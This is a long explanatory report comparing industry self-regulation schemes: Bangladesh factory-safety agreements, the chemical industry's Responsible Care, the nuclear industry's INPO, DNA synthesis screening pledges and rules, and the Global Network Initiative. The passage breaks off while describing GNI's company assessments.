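Since 2013, Bangladeshi law has required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. The government barely enforced the rule, which many owners saw as a step towards collective bargaining. In 2017 and 2018, Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, studied what happened when the Alliance enforced the rule. Her sample was 84 supplier factories with nearly 92,000 workers. She randomly chose about half of the factories to enter the Alliance's committee programme at once, while the others waited. The Alliance trained some committee members for two days, approved each committee's plan and then monitored it for six months. Factories that repeatedly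 failed to send evidence of progress risked suspension.

Some months into the programme, 56% of its committees had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of committees in the other factories. Factories in the programme scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on a safety index, a small improvement that showed up mostly in the researchers' own checks of the factory floor. Visits to factory clinics were about 15% lower, although only 62 factories had usable records. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, but this could have been due to chance or to workers becoming more willing to report minor injuries.

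Boudreau found no sign that factories cut wages or jobs to pay for this, and productivity did not fall noticeably. Most of the benefits went to better-managed factories. In badly managed ones, compliance hardly improved and workers became less satisfied with their jobs, perhaps because a committee that management ignored had raised their hopes. A few months after the intensive monitoring ended, factories in the programme still complied better with the law, but their safety advantage had halved and was no longer statistically significant.

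The Alliance helped fund the study but could not block its publication. The Alliance had recorded that all the committees in 13 of the programme's factories had done risk assessments, but the researchers found that none of them had. A couple of the factories had falsified the record. Structural repairs are easier to verify than committee work, but these discrepancies are still a reason to be cautious about the schemes' own figures.

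All 84 factories belonged to the Alliance, so the experiment measures the effect of enforcing one rule more strictly. It can't show what the Alliance's building inspections achieved or whether the Bangladesh Accord did better. The committees did not speed up building repairs, and the study was too small to measure an effect on deaths.

Bossavie and colleagues studied the whole industry using national labour surveys from 2003 to 2016. They compared garment workers with workers in a weighted mix of other industries where wages and conditions had followed a similar path before the collapse. After the collapse, an index of working conditions in the garment industry rose by 0.45 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, a much bigger improvement than the safety committees produced. Relative to the same group, women's wages were about 20% higher in 2013, no different in 2015, and 20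 to 25% lower in 2016. Men's wages ended up roughly where they would have been anyway.

These results reflect everything that changed after Rana Plaza, including a rise in the minimum wage in December 2013 and brands' new reluctance to use small subcontractors, so they can't isolate the effect of the Bangladesh Accord or the Alliance. The fall in women's pay is still worrying, because one explanation is that factories recovered the cost of better conditions from the workers with the fewest other job options.

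### The owners' objections and the handover

Factory owners complained that brands demanded expensive repairs while pushing for lower prices, and the evidence largely supports them. Bossavie and colleagues report that factories paid for most of the repairs themselves, despite some help from the two schemes. Some raised their workers' production targets to cover the cost, and others went out of business. Article 22 should have prevented this, but factories could not enforce it because they were not parties to the contract.

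Owners also complained about sovereignty, because foreign companies and a committee in which owners had no vote were deciding which Bangladeshi factories could supply much of the Western market. Suppliers sat only on an advisory board. Many owners and officials thought a Bangladeshi body should inspect the factories. One factory that had lost its customers went to court, and in 2018 the High Court ordered the Bangladesh Accord to close its operations in the country. The Accord's supporters feared that domestic inspectors, who had failed before Rana Plaza, would be too weak to replace it.

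The two sides reached a compromise, which the Supreme Court accepted in May 2019. A new Bangladeshi organisation, the RMG ("ready-made garments") Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in June 2020. Factory owners, brands and unions have equal numbers of seats on its board. This answered the owners' objection but made the compliance body less independent, since the companies under inspection now help run it.

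The council could inspect factories, but keeping the brands' own commitments legally binding still required a contract. The unions and brands therefore signed the International Accord, which took effect on 1 September 2021. In 2023 they renewed it for three years, with an automatic extension of another three, and added a separate, binding Bangladesh Safety Agreement.

The Alliance had already closed at the end of 2018. Twenty-two of its 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon, which was still overseeing factory safety in mid-2023.

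A Bangladeshi manufacturer, writing in FashionUnited, credits regulation, buyers, public scrutiny and "enforceable mechanisms" with improving the industry, and argues that Bangladesh's stronger factories no longer compete on price alone.

### Pakistan and the position in 2026

In September 2012, more than 250 workers died in a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, weeks after auditors certified the factory to an international labour standard. Pakistan did not get an agreement like Bangladesh's until 2023. By 31 August 2026, the Pakistan Accord covered 452 factories with about 520,000 workers, and its complaints system had received 780 cases, according to Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026).

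The signatories renewed the Pakistan Accord from January 2026, and it will continue automatically to the end of 2029. But IndustriALL (2026) reported that four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and LPP, did not intend to sign again. They were free to leave because the contract bound them only until it expired.

The system has so far kept growing despite such refusals. In September 2026 the International Accord announced its 300th signatory, the most any of these agreements has had. Its brands buy about $26 billion of goods a year from more than 2,000 factories in the two countries.

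Bangladesh still accounts for most of those factories. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 of them as of 30 June and lists 156,325 safety hazards. The council's inspectors had confirmed that 81% were fixed, and including repairs that factories had reported as ready for checking raises the rate to 88%. The council calculates these rates by a method introduced in January 2026, so the 81% does not mean that safety has got worse since 2018. Nearly two-fifths of the hazards were found after a factory's first inspection, which suggests that a single round of checks and repairs would not have been enough.

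The Bangladesh Safety Agreement expires on 31 December 2026. The parties are preparing to negotiate its renewal while hundreds of factories still have unfixed hazards.

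## Chemical plants and nuclear power stations

The brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord made pledges about other companies' factories. American chemical makers and nuclear power companies had earlier made pledges about their own plants, in each case after a disaster. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, did not require outside inspection for its first 15 years. According to studies of that period, its members cut pollution no faster than other companies, and perhaps more slowly. The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every American nuclear power station and grades it in private. The stations have run much better since then, but INPO is only one of several likely reasons.

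### Why one company's accident worries the others

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Only one company ran the reactor, but the shares of American electric utilities as a group lost value. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later said the industry had learned that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) uses his remark to illustrate how outsiders often punish a whole industry because they can't tell careful companies from careless ones. For example, when the American government could not work out which firms had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up.

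In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

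A shared fate gives careful companies a reason to help or push careless ones to improve. But it also gives all of them a reason to improve the industry's image without changing their plants. King and Lenox compare chemical makers with fishermen, who have to protect the fish because they lose their living if they overfish. A chemical company mainly needs to protect its reputation, and a trade association can work on that directly.

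Barnett and King's results suggest that Responsible Care protected the industry's reputation. After Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more than it would have before. This harm shrank once the programme existed, especially when the accident happened at a member company. Companies benefited from this whether or not their plants had become cleaner or safer.

### What Responsible Care required

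The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the programme in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. All of its roughly 180 members had to take part. They made most of the industry's output, but thousands of smaller plants stayed outside. In King and Lenox's data, 130 of roughly 1,500 chemical firms took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the participants owned about a third of the plants.

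Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, customers' handling of products, and emergency planning with neighbours. They set out what companies should organise, but companies chose their own targets. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy this by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

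Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Outsiders had little success in checking for themselves. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation. In 1992 the group phoned 192 plants belonging to members and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants phoned. The association introduced a peer review in 1996, but the reviewers looked at a company's management procedures and did not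 check whether it was obeying the law. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, which gave King and Lenox unusually good data. They followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

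Large plants and plants in dirty lines of business release more, so the researchers gave each plant a relative score:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

They measured the difference in standard deviations and averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight.

The companies that joined tended to be bigger, better known, and dirtier for their size and type of business than those that didn't. This fits the prediction that a pledge without checks will attract poor performers. After 1990, members' relative emissions improved by 0.045 standard deviations a year less than non-members' did. When the researchers instead compared each company with its own record, the gap was 0.070 but no longer statistically significant. This comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could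 easily have missed a real effect.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over these years, but after 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn campaigners' and regulators' attention to the companies that had not joined. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

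Companies that find it hard to cut pollution may join to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant studied.

An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the idea with an example. Suppose regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Since Dow must now spend the money anyway, joining Responsible Care costs it less. Joining also brings Dow's Louisiana plant into the programme, although nothing has changed there. If plants like the one in Louisiana then become cleaner than similar plants owned by non-members, the difference can be attributed to the programme.

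Across 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, membership in the chemical industry's voluntary program raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of reductions.

This method also assumes that pressure on one plant does not affect pollution at the company's other plants. The programme would look better than it was if Dow used cleaner technology from New Jersey in Louisiana, and worse than it was if Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana. The result also varies with the sample and the measure of pollution. The earlier draft covered 2,735 plants and found no effect on average, with increases of 7 to 9% in only some of its calculations. The evidence that Responsible Care made pollution worse is therefore fairly weak, but none of these studies found that it reduced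 members' pollution on average.

### Accidents and compulsory certification

The same two economists got a much more favourable result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a cut of 69.3%. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100, though even that would have saved $180 million a year.

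The larger estimate needs some caution because the study also puts the reduction in process-safety accidents and accidents involving breaches of the codes at 5.75 per 100 plants, which is more than the reduction in accidents overall. Still, both methods favour the programme, and it is plausible that it would do better on accidents than on pollution. An explosion can wreck a company's own plant, injure its workers and bring bad publicity, while a legal release of toxic waste usually costs it very little. A company can therefore gain from good safety advice even if nobody checks its compliance, but it has less reason to spend money on reducing pollution.

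According to Li and colleagues, by 2002 government rules had caught up with the programme's codes and outsiders were losing interest in it. That June the association voted to require third-party certification. The rule took effect in 2005, and every member had to obtain a certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. In the Tuck School of Business article, King says that his research with Lenox had a direct role in improving the programme, according to a federal report.

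The new rule addressed the criticism that members graded themselves, but researchers have not found that it changed much. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants and other plants before and after 2005, using 1996–2010 data on 821 plants, and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

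One likely explanation is that the certifiers check a company's management system, so a plant with good procedures can pass despite high emissions. Another is that members knew from 2002 that certification was coming, and a comparison that starts in 2005 would miss any improvements they had already made in preparation. Members may also have had less room to reduce accidents. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found that members were no longer significantly safer than other companies between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme's benefit was confined to its early years or that the rest of the industry caught up.

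### How INPO evaluates a station

The nuclear companies founded INPO in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. That meant only 27 companies in 2007. In that year's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that the companies oversee INPO but have also given it "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on any of them.

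The companies also provide all of INPO's money, so its inspections, unlike the certification of chemical companies, are not third-party audits.

INPO's staff monitor stations between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says INPO collects data on equipment, power output and unplanned events, and turns them into indicators. With these, the managers of a three-reactor station can compare its reactors, and head office can compare its stations with the rest of the industry.

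About every two years, a team visits the station for roughly two weeks. It includes INPO staff as well as operators, engineers and managers on loan from other nuclear companies. They watch crews at work, follow maintenance jobs and interview staff. They judge what they see against INPO's own objectives, which aim for excellent practice and go beyond what the law requires. People who run a control room themselves are hard to mislead about how one should work. They also have a personal stake in the result, because a serious accident at this station could close their own. The borrowed inspectors also take good ideas back to their own companies.

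The team writes up the station's strengths and "areas for improvement", and INPO grades the station overall from 1 (the best) to 4. INPO sends the results to the company and does not publish them.

The chief executives must then meet to discuss the evaluations. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, describes INPO's president showing a roomful of chief executives the latest grades, with each company named. The head of a badly run station has to sit among the people whose businesses it endangers. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to the involvement of top executives and to harsh but private peer review. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units in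 Ohio.

A bad grade can also cost a company money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the nuclear companies own together, has taken INPO's grades into account when setting premiums. Its policies cover property damage, decontamination and the cost of interruptions to the electricity supply, according to *Our Partners*, a list of nuclear organisations. Because the companies own the insurer, the others would share the cost of an accident at a badly run station, and they can charge its owner higher premiums beforehand.

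INPO's last resort is to tell the government. King and Lenox report that it had twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC.

### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of this system came at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's station in Pennsylvania, which had two working reactors. INPO evaluated it in December 1985 and listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. Some operators had been reading unauthorised material on duty. In January INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low". He warned that careless radiation control might spread contamination off the site, and said that nothing would change until the chairman personally faced up to the problem.

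The regulator was pressing the company too. In June 1986 the NRC fined it $200,000 for a series of operator errors and wrote to the chairman about the operators' complacency.

Neither warning worked. In March 1987 the NRC received information that operators had at times left the control room unattended or slept on duty. Its investigators confirmed this, as Stello (1988) recounts in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*. On 31 March the NRC ordered the company to shut down both reactors and not restart either until it had submitted a detailed plan for running the station safely.

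INPO then turned from the operators to their managers. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the company about its "serious performance problems". Three Mile Island Alert quotes him as calling Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blaming a major breakdown in management. John Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, writing that it raised no new substantive issues, and resigned five days later.

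The NRC voted to let the station restart in April 1989, two years after the shutdown. By then the closure had cost the company about $250 million in plant modifications, replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine, the largest in the NRC's history, was less than 1% of that cost.

INPO deserves credit for identifying the problem at Peach Bottom early. Fourteen months before the shutdown, it told the chairman that the station's management was failing. But the private warning did not get the station fixed, although people often cite the case as a success for peer pressure. Pate's second letter came when the reactors had been idle for nine months, and once it reached the NRC, the company could no longer treat it as a private matter. The president resigned after criticism from the rest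 of the industry, but that criticism was much harder to ignore because the government had closed the station.

### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. Reliability is related to safety, though not identical to it, because many of the faults that force a reactor to shut down suddenly could also start an accident. The United States has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979.

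Rees, who studied INPO closely, considers it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed history, however. Researchers compared members of Responsible Care with non-members, but nobody can do the same for INPO because every American nuclear operator joined it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their earlier draft that a programme's effect is difficult to isolate when nearly every company in an industry joins at about the same time.

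The NRC also tightened its rules on training, equipment and emergency planning after Three Mile Island. It has its own inspectors at every station, and it can shut a reactor down, which INPO cannot do. Rees himself called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox think the threat of NRC action explains much of INPO's success, and argue that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from well-informed outsiders.

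Still, the chemical industry also had a federal regulator, and Responsible Care did not reduce its members' pollution. The difference may lie in how well each industry's private body complemented its regulator. INPO's inspectors found problems that would interest the NRC, and a company that ignored those findings risked a shutdown costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The chemical association collected companies' self-assessments, so it had little to tell a regulator, and breaking its codes was often legal.

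At first, limited competition and regulated prices also made cooperation easier than it is in most industries. For INPO's first two decades, most nuclear companies were local monopolies, and state regulators set their prices. They could often recover the cost of safety work from customers, and they lost little by sharing what they knew with companies in other states.

From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that earned the market price for their power. Those owners now lost sales whenever a reactor was shut down. A few large companies also bought many of the reactors and could spread good practice among them. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that these changes raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%, mainly through fewer and shorter outages. The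 economist Catherine Hausman found that safety did not deteriorate at the reactors that were sold, and improved on some measures.

These studies explain part of the later improvement, but not the gains of the 1980s and early 1990s, when ownership had hardly changed. INPO and the NRC are the most likely causes of those earlier gains. They worked on the same stations and often on the same problems, so dividing the credit between them is largely guesswork.

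### Should the grades be public?

INPO argues that confidentiality makes people candid. An inspector can spot a leaking valve unaided, but often learns about a near miss or a sleeping colleague only because someone mentions it. People have more reason to stay quiet if their answers may appear in a newspaper, be used in a lawsuit or lead to an NRC fine. Inspectors borrowed from one company may also write more bluntly about another when their words will stay inside the industry.

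American courts have given this argument some weight. INPO shares certain safety reports with the NRC on condition that the agency does not release them, and a campaign group sued to see them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* that the government could withhold information that a company had volunteered and would not normally make public. The judges were concerned that companies would otherwise stop volunteering it.

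The first argument for publishing INPO's grades is that people who live near the stations bear much of the risk but can't find out whether INPO considers their local station one of the best in the country or one of the worst. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking INPO's work. Because factories had to publish their emissions, researchers could show that Responsible Care was not reducing pollution. If INPO published its grades, researchers could test whether badly graded stations later have more accidents and whether INPO is more lenient with its largest members. And at Peach Bottom, the company's president left only after INPO's criticism had reached people outside the industry.

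The Bangladesh Accord published its inspection reports, and factories still repaired most of the hazards. This only partly answers INPO's case for confidentiality, because an engineer can find an overloaded column without relying on staff to admit problems. A compromise would be to publish each station's grade and keep the interviews and detailed findings private. But companies would have much more reason to dispute grades and coach staff before a visit if a grade could affect their share price or a local campaign to close the station.

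INPO's secrecy is easier to accept because the NRC inspects the same stations and publishes most of its reports. Without a regulator, the public would depend on INPO for information. The two bodies also work closely together, and both prepared the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States reports to other governments on its nuclear safety.

### Reactor start-ups and the end of full coverage

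INPO's complete coverage may not last. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, April 2026) reported that several companies developing new reactors were reluctant to join. TerraPower has become the first advanced-reactor company to join, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

Jack Devanney, a reactor designer, argues that the big utilities control INPO and do not want to help new competitors. He also complains that INPO is a monopoly with too much paperwork, that its dues are about as large as a plant's liability insurance premium, and that it pursues safety regardless of cost. The objection about competition is serious because the companies that would send inspectors to a start-up's reactor may also compete with the start-up to sell electricity.

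The established companies are equally worried that a start-up outside INPO would be a free rider, and that they would all suffer if it had an accident.

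## DNA synthesis and internet companies: two earlier technology pledges

Companies that make DNA to order have long worried about competitors outside their pledge, as nuclear companies worry about start-ups outside INPO. Several of the largest agreed in 2009 to check orders for dangerous genetic material, and a competitor that skips the checks can charge less. Their association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), says its members have about 80% of the world's capacity, but no outside body checks whether they keep the promise. Outside assessors do check the members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), internet and telecoms companies that promise to protect users from government censorship and surveillance. But the GNI has few member companies, and the law prevents them from showing assessors some of the most important government demands.

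### What the gene synthesis companies promise

Biologists can order genes online from companies that make the DNA and ship it. This has sped up medical research, but a company that makes whatever customers request could supply someone who wants to make a dangerous virus or toxin.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the industry's attempts to prevent this. A newspaper's test in 2006 found that many companies screened their orders only some of the time or not at all. That summer seven companies formed a consortium and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

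The companies also wanted to influence the law. In 2004 Congress had made it a serious crime to produce the smallpox virus without permission, and had defined the virus so broadly that companies feared prosecution for filling an innocent order. They wanted clear regulation in place before anything went wrong, whereas the chocolate makers had offered their pledge to get rid of a bill.

In 2009, DNA synthesis companies nearly adopted a much weaker standard. A group of German firms had drafted a code under which human experts would examine any order that resembled a known threat. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper check without experts. Critics said it would be less effective than what many companies were already doing, and its backers withdrew it by September. On 19 November, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA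 Technologies in founding the IGSC.

The founding companies promised to apply a common protocol to every synthetic gene order, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). Members compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. If an order raises concern, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Members also agree to keep records, refuse orders they cannot clear and contact the authorities about suspicious ones.

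Before joining the IGSC, a company has to show that it can screen orders. The IGSC does not require another test after that, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a review by EBRC, an American engineering-biology research group. A member that later cut its screening staff could therefore remain in good standing unless someone noticed.

Customers mostly have to trust a member's own claim that it complies. For example, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron attests to its own compliance on a web page, *Sequence screening*, and promises to update the statement if it stops complying. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, calls the system "largely an honor system" (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). He was arguing for a law that would bind his competitors, but the description fits because the pledge has no inspections after a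 member joins.

### Where the 80% comes from

The IGSC's claim to 80% of the market began with its five founding companies. Their announcement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, put their combined share of worldwide gene synthesis capacity at about 80%. Bionity's 2009 piece of the same title attributed the figure to the companies themselves.

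Other publications soon changed what the figure measured. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported that the five companies produced 80% of all synthesised genes, and European Biotechnology Science and Industry News said they held 80% of the synthetic DNA market. These quantities differ because a company can leave much of its equipment idle, and because whole genes were only a small part of the synthetic DNA business at the time.

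The number then stayed the same while the consortium grew. By 2022 the IGSC had 23 members, but a later press release carried by SynBioBeta said that it had "grown to represent" approximately 80% of capacity since 2009, the same share its five founders had claimed at the start. The Institute for Progress's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* likewise says that the consortium has come to include roughly 80% of the industry. It seems likely that people kept repeating the founders' estimate without measuring the market again, although new companies outside the IGSC may have grown just as fast as its membership.

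The IGSC's share is much smaller when measured by number of companies. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that there are more than 700 known providers worldwide and that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Even if the IGSC had doubled in size since 2022, it would include fewer than one in ten of them. The 80% figure could still be right, since a few large companies could own most of the capacity, and some providers may screen without advertising it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, find that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

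For this pledge, the number of companies that haven't joined may matter more than their share of capacity. Soy buyers could reduce clearing by taking most of the market away from offending farmers. The DNA companies are trying to stop a very small number of malicious customers, each of whom needs only one willing supplier. If members with 80% of capacity all refuse an order, the customer can still try the other companies. The pledge makes that search slower and riskier, particularly if companies report the orders they refuse, but 80% coverage does not mean 80% of the danger is prevented.

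The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set a goal for 2030 that is measured in companies rather than capacity. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) calls for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also calls for disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor cannot easily tell which providers are lax. The Bangladesh Accord could publish its inspectors' findings about each factory, but a public list of DNA companies that failed a test would show bad actors where to order. An outside compliance body would probably have to report failures privately to the company and the government, and publish only totals.

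### The cost of screening

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes keeps falling, but the cost of screening is fairly fixed. Software can do most of the screening, she said, but when an order comes close to a match, a well-paid employee has to spend time finding out what it is and whether the customer is allowed to have it.

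Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software flags one order in 100 and that an expert's review of each flagged order costs $300. Screening then adds an average of $3 to every order, which is 0.3% of the price of a $1,000 gene but 6% of the price of a $50 gene. The advantage of skipping screening therefore grows as DNA gets cheaper.

Members also deliver some orders late and turn away some paying customers. Gammack warns that companies that don't screen may win this business. Those companies also benefit from the trust that members' checks earn for the industry, without doing the checks themselves. Members avoid the risk of supplying a terrorist, which could ruin them, but that risk is so remote that a small company under price pressure might accept it.

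This helps explain why the leading companies have asked for regulation. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, have endorsed screening bills, according to Mehta and Hopkins. A law would make their competitors bear the same cost. Large companies can also absorb that cost more easily than small ones, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench the incumbents. They suggest that small providers could buy screening from specialist firms instead of building their own systems.

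### American, British and European rules

When the American government first considered the problem, it chose voluntary guidance. An interagency group that met from 2007 reasoned that officials could update guidance as the science changed and would not have to build a regulatory agency. *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, made a similar case for "soft" governance, arguing that regulations are slow to write and hard to modify. The Department of Health and Human Services published its guidance in 2010 and did not finalise an update until 2023.

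In 2024 the White House tried to use the government's buying power. Its new framework would require scientists with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA from providers that self-attested to meeting a minimum standard. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision or replacement of the framework within 90 days. It arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation that has long campaigned for screening, describes the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy will come fully into force in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must screen orders with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and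 keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

NIST will run realistic tests on both the screening tools and the suppliers, which is the check that the IGSC never had. Buyers face the heaviest penalties. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories order.

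The policy does not bind companies and laboratories that take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that sells to customers with and without federal funding may decide to screen everyone, since running two systems is awkward, but one that sells only to customers without it has little reason to start screening. A later president can also change the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding from Congress.

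Two bills would go further. S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has a counterpart, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in the term that starts in January 2027.

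Britain published guidance for providers and customers in October 2024, but it is voluntary and has no enforcement comparable to the American funding rule. The European Commission proposed a binding law in December 2025 that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen. Member states would audit providers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the law to be adopted in 2027.

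China has no national screening rules, although large Chinese providers such as BGI have joined the IGSC and attest that they follow its standards. American rules may influence other foreign companies. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and think requirements for access to that market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. The estimate of half assumes rules for the whole American market, which only a law like the two pending bills could impose.

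### What the internet companies promise

The Global Network Initiative came out of a scandal over internet companies' conduct in China. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Google opened a censored Chinese search engine in 2006. Members of Congress summoned the companies to hearings and proposed the Global Online Freedom Act to restrict their cooperation with repressive governments.

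Congress never passed it. In 2008 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched GNI together with human rights organisations, academics and investors. Its principles cover freedom of expression and privacy. Member companies promise to consider the risks to users before entering a country or launching a product there. When a government demands user data or the removal of content, they should ask for the demand in writing, check that it has a legal basis, interpret it as narrowly as they can, and consider challenging it if it appears unlawful. They should also tell users what they have blocked and why, where the law allows.

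Companies do not promise to refuse every demand. A company with staff in a country can rarely defy a lawful order there without putting them at risk of arrest, and leaving may push users onto a local service that protects them less. The pledge therefore concerns how a company handles a demand more than what happens to the user. A company that obeys an order to hand over a dissident's emails could have kept its promise or broken it, depending on how it handled the order.

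GNI has stayed small. Five years after its launch, it had seven company members: Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook, Evoca, Procera and Websense. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles* reports that the 2018/2019 assessments covered 11 companies, including Nokia, Orange and Vodafone. Apple, Twitter and China's internet companies did not join during the first decade.

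A count of members understates GNI's reach, because Google, Facebook and Microsoft together hold data on billions of people. But in a country where the government relies on a local telephone company or social network, American companies' policies may protect very few users.

### How GNI assesses a company

An outside assessor examines each company every two to three years. The board uses the assessor's report to decide whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to put the principles into practice and is getting better at it. GNI's *The Assessment Toolkit* sets out this test.

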